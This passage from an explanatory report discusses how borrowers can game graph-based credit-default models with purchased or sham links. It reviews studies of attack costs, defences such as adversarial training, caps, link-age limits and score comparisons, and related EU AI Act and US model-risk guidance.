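so a score of 0.5 rises to 0.75 after one purchase and 0.875 after two. This is the same as averaging the borrower's score with that of a perfect neighbour each time. But the price of $10,000 looks much too high, since BoostMyScore charged at most $4,000 per account. A lender who used the higher figure could wrongly conclude that the attack doesn't pay.

Successful attacks on undefended models made an average profit of $400,000 to $600,000 on the Home Credit data. These figures count the whole loan as the attacker's gain, which is realistic only if the attacker repays nothing. With profits this large, most of the prices in the table hardly mattered.

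The models had to detect fraud in the payment data, which covered about 600,000 transactions. The attacker could change the card type for $20, the email domain for $0.20 and the device type for $0.10. The average profit ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. In the worst case, an attack could change the prediction for nearly every transaction in the test data.

One defence is to ignore everything an attacker can change. On the Home Credit data, this reduced accuracy from 68.0% to 55.6%, not much better than random guessing at 50.1%. On the payments data, accuracy fell from 75.5% to 68.5%. But in a third test, on detecting automated Twitter accounts, it fell only from 77.5% to 77.3%, and Kireev and colleagues concluded that no other defence was worth trying there. A lender should make the same comparison for its links before paying for a complicated defence.

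Adversarial training with the same attack budget for every applicant gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers on the Home Credit data, and one version increased the attackers' profit. Letting the budget grow with the size of the loan worked better. Even training against attackers assumed to want at least $1 million in profit cut the success rate of attacks by 40% with no loss of accuracy.

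This protection depends on good estimates of the attacker's costs and gains, and Kireev and colleagues call this dependence the main limitation of their work. In their tests, they also treat each fact about an applicant as independent of the others. In a graph, adding one neighbour can change the effect of adding the next, so the search has to recalculate the score after each added link.

### Why random link removal is a weaker test

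A simpler test deletes some links at random and measures how much accuracy the model loses. This test can miss weaknesses like the one in Lena's case. No matter which one, two or three of her links it deletes, the average of her remaining neighbours stays between 0.6 and 0.8, so the lender still refuses her. The model seems stable, although she could buy an approval for $160.

Randomly removing links doesn't test the effect of added links or involve a search for harmful changes. If the model takes a plain average over a client's neighbours, random removal makes that average noisier but doesn't push it in any particular direction, as long as some neighbours remain. A borrower who falsifies links pushes his average in the direction he wants. Accuracy over all clients can also hide a large change in one client's score.

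The test can still show what happens when data are missing, for example because some clients make most of their transfers through another bank. In *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning*, Heidrich, Heidemann and colleagues (2026) ran it on the Elliptic dataset, which has 203,769 Bitcoin transactions and 234,355 links that show how money moved between them. The task was to identify illicit transactions.

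They calculated 24 kinds of information from the graph, added them to the transactions' own data and trained ordinary classifiers on the combined data. They then removed 25% or 50% of the links at random and repeated the procedure. The table gives the average F1 score for five classifiers over repeated runs.

| Information from the graph | All links | 25% removed | 50% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
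| None | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Descriptions computed by GNNs | 0.921 | 0.897 | 0.888 |
| Proximity (which nodes are close together) | 0.896 | 0.869 | 0.809 |
| Communities (which densely linked group a node is in) | 0.882 | 0.871 | 0.864 |
| Centrality (for example, the number of links) | 0.852 | 0.842 | 0.828 |

A lender should test the effect of lost links on the classifier it uses, because results differ between classifiers. On average, the results of Heidrich and colleagues support their conclusion that GNN descriptions are the most robust and that proximity loses its value fastest. The result was different for XGBoost, the most accurate classifier, which scored 0.920 without the graph. With GNN descriptions it scored 0.938, but this fell to 0.918 after a quarter of the links were lost. With proximity it scored 0.951, and still 0.928 after half of the links were lost. Much of the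 average fall for proximity came from a support vector machine, which dropped from 0.872 to 0.556.

The study recalculated the information from the graph before training, so it measures how well a model can learn from an incomplete graph. It doesn't measure what happens when links disappear after training, and it includes no false links.

### Age limits and caps

A lender could count only links that are at least, say, six months old. This would have slowed piggybacking, provided the lender measured the age of the link, not the account, but a patient attacker could wait until the link was old enough. An age limit would do the most harm to recent immigrants, young adults and new firms, whose real links are all recent. None of the default studies described earlier tested one.

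A minimum value is probably weaker, because a sham transfer of $1,000 costs little if the money comes back. No study has tested this rule directly either. Results from Kim and colleagues suggest that a lender could ignore the smallest invoices without losing much. For personal transfers, a minimum value would be unfair to poorer clients, who may support each other with small sums.

A cap limits the weight the model gives any one neighbour. In the earlier example where one new link took half the total weight, a cap of 25% would make the predicted chance of default 45% instead of 31%. The cap would not stop Lena, who spreads her attack over four links.

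Capping the weight of each neighbour can hide real risk, such as a firm's dependence on one large partner that has defaulted. The lender could cap only the neighbours who improve a score, but this would hurt a new client whose only link is to a reliable relative. If a client has two neighbours, the model can't give each of them less than half of the weight unless the rest goes to something else, such as the client's own record. Tests of the soft median on citation graphs suggest that limiting the influence of unusual neighbours can help, but the studies of default prediction did not test a cap.

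### Comparing scores and looking for new links

A lender can also score each applicant twice, with and without the graph, and look more closely at approvals that depend on links. This shows where a false link would matter, though not whether any link is false.

In the Korean approval simulation, the old score would have refused at least 12% of the companies and 23% of the sole proprietors that the score with DefaultGNN approved. A lender that checked every such case would have a lot of work and would mostly be checking the applicants the graph was meant to help.

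Cases with large differences could go to a loan officer, who can ask for an invoice, a contract or an explanation. The default studies don't measure how well people recognise false links, and piggybacking suggests that the record alone is often not enough to recognise them. A lender could measure its officers' success by also giving them a random sample of cases with small differences, then comparing their judgements with later defaults. Reviews take time, and a newcomer may have fewer documents to show.

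The lender can look for sudden new links by recalculating today's score using only the links that existed three months ago. Lena's predicted chance of default would be 69% with the old links and 50% with all of them, so the new links account for the whole difference. Three months is longer than the few weeks in which BoostMyScore promised results, so the comparison would cover customers who applied for a loan as soon as their scores improved.

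The default studies provide no evidence on how many false links this comparison would catch or how many honest clients it would flag. People often form real links shortly before they need a loan, for example when they marry, move or start a business, so a warning should lead to a question rather than an automatic refusal. For a client who had no links three months ago, the comparison is between a score with the graph and one without it.

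For each control, the lender should repeat the search for the cheapest attack with the control switched on, because an attacker may find another way to get approved. It should also count how many applicants who later repaid their loans would have been refused or delayed, with separate counts for newcomers and for clients with few links.

### Legal duties in the EU and the US

The EU AI Act regulates some uses of AI as "high-risk". Recital 58, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes systems that evaluate the credit score or creditworthiness of natural persons. That description would not cover a model that scores only companies, but it probably would cover one that scores sole proprietors. According to William Fry's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, which discusses the European Commission's draft guidelines, the credit category has an exception for fraud detection. A separate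 program that only looks for false links might qualify, but the credit-scoring model would not.

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. GLACIS's *Annex III Classification*, a summary by a compliance company, lists data poisoning and adversarial attacks among the weaknesses Article 15 covers. False links could count as either. Article 15 doesn't specify how many false links a model must withstand or how much an attack should cost, so a lender has to choose its own test and justify it. The Act also requires human oversight, which is another reason to decide in advance when a loan officer can overrule the score.

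These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the Omnibus moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. The deadline for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Tech Jacks Solutions reported this change while the text was still provisional.

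The delay is partly due to late technical standards, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Providers of high-risk systems will also need a plan for monitoring them in use. The official text on EUR-Lex gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan, only three months before the duties for credit scoring begin.

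The main US guidance on bank models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued on 17 April with two other banking regulators to replace guidance from 2011. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers AI models that are neither generative nor agentic, so it would normally apply to a GNN that predicts default.

The guidance is not enforceable, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it, but they can act if poor management of a model leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance recommends testing models before use, having independent experts challenge them, comparing predictions with real outcomes and monitoring performance. Its sections on testing and validation don't mention deliberate manipulation, but a bank could look for it by comparing predictions with outcomes. If approved clients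 with many new links default more often than the model predicted, some of those links may be false.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also entitles a refused applicant to the specific reasons for the decision. When a model uses links, the true reason may be that a neighbour has missed payments, and disclosing it could reveal that neighbour's finances. A dishonest applicant can also learn from a precise reason which link to change before applying again. The lender could reduce this second problem by including repeat applications in its search for the cheapest attack and by checking which links changed after a refusal.
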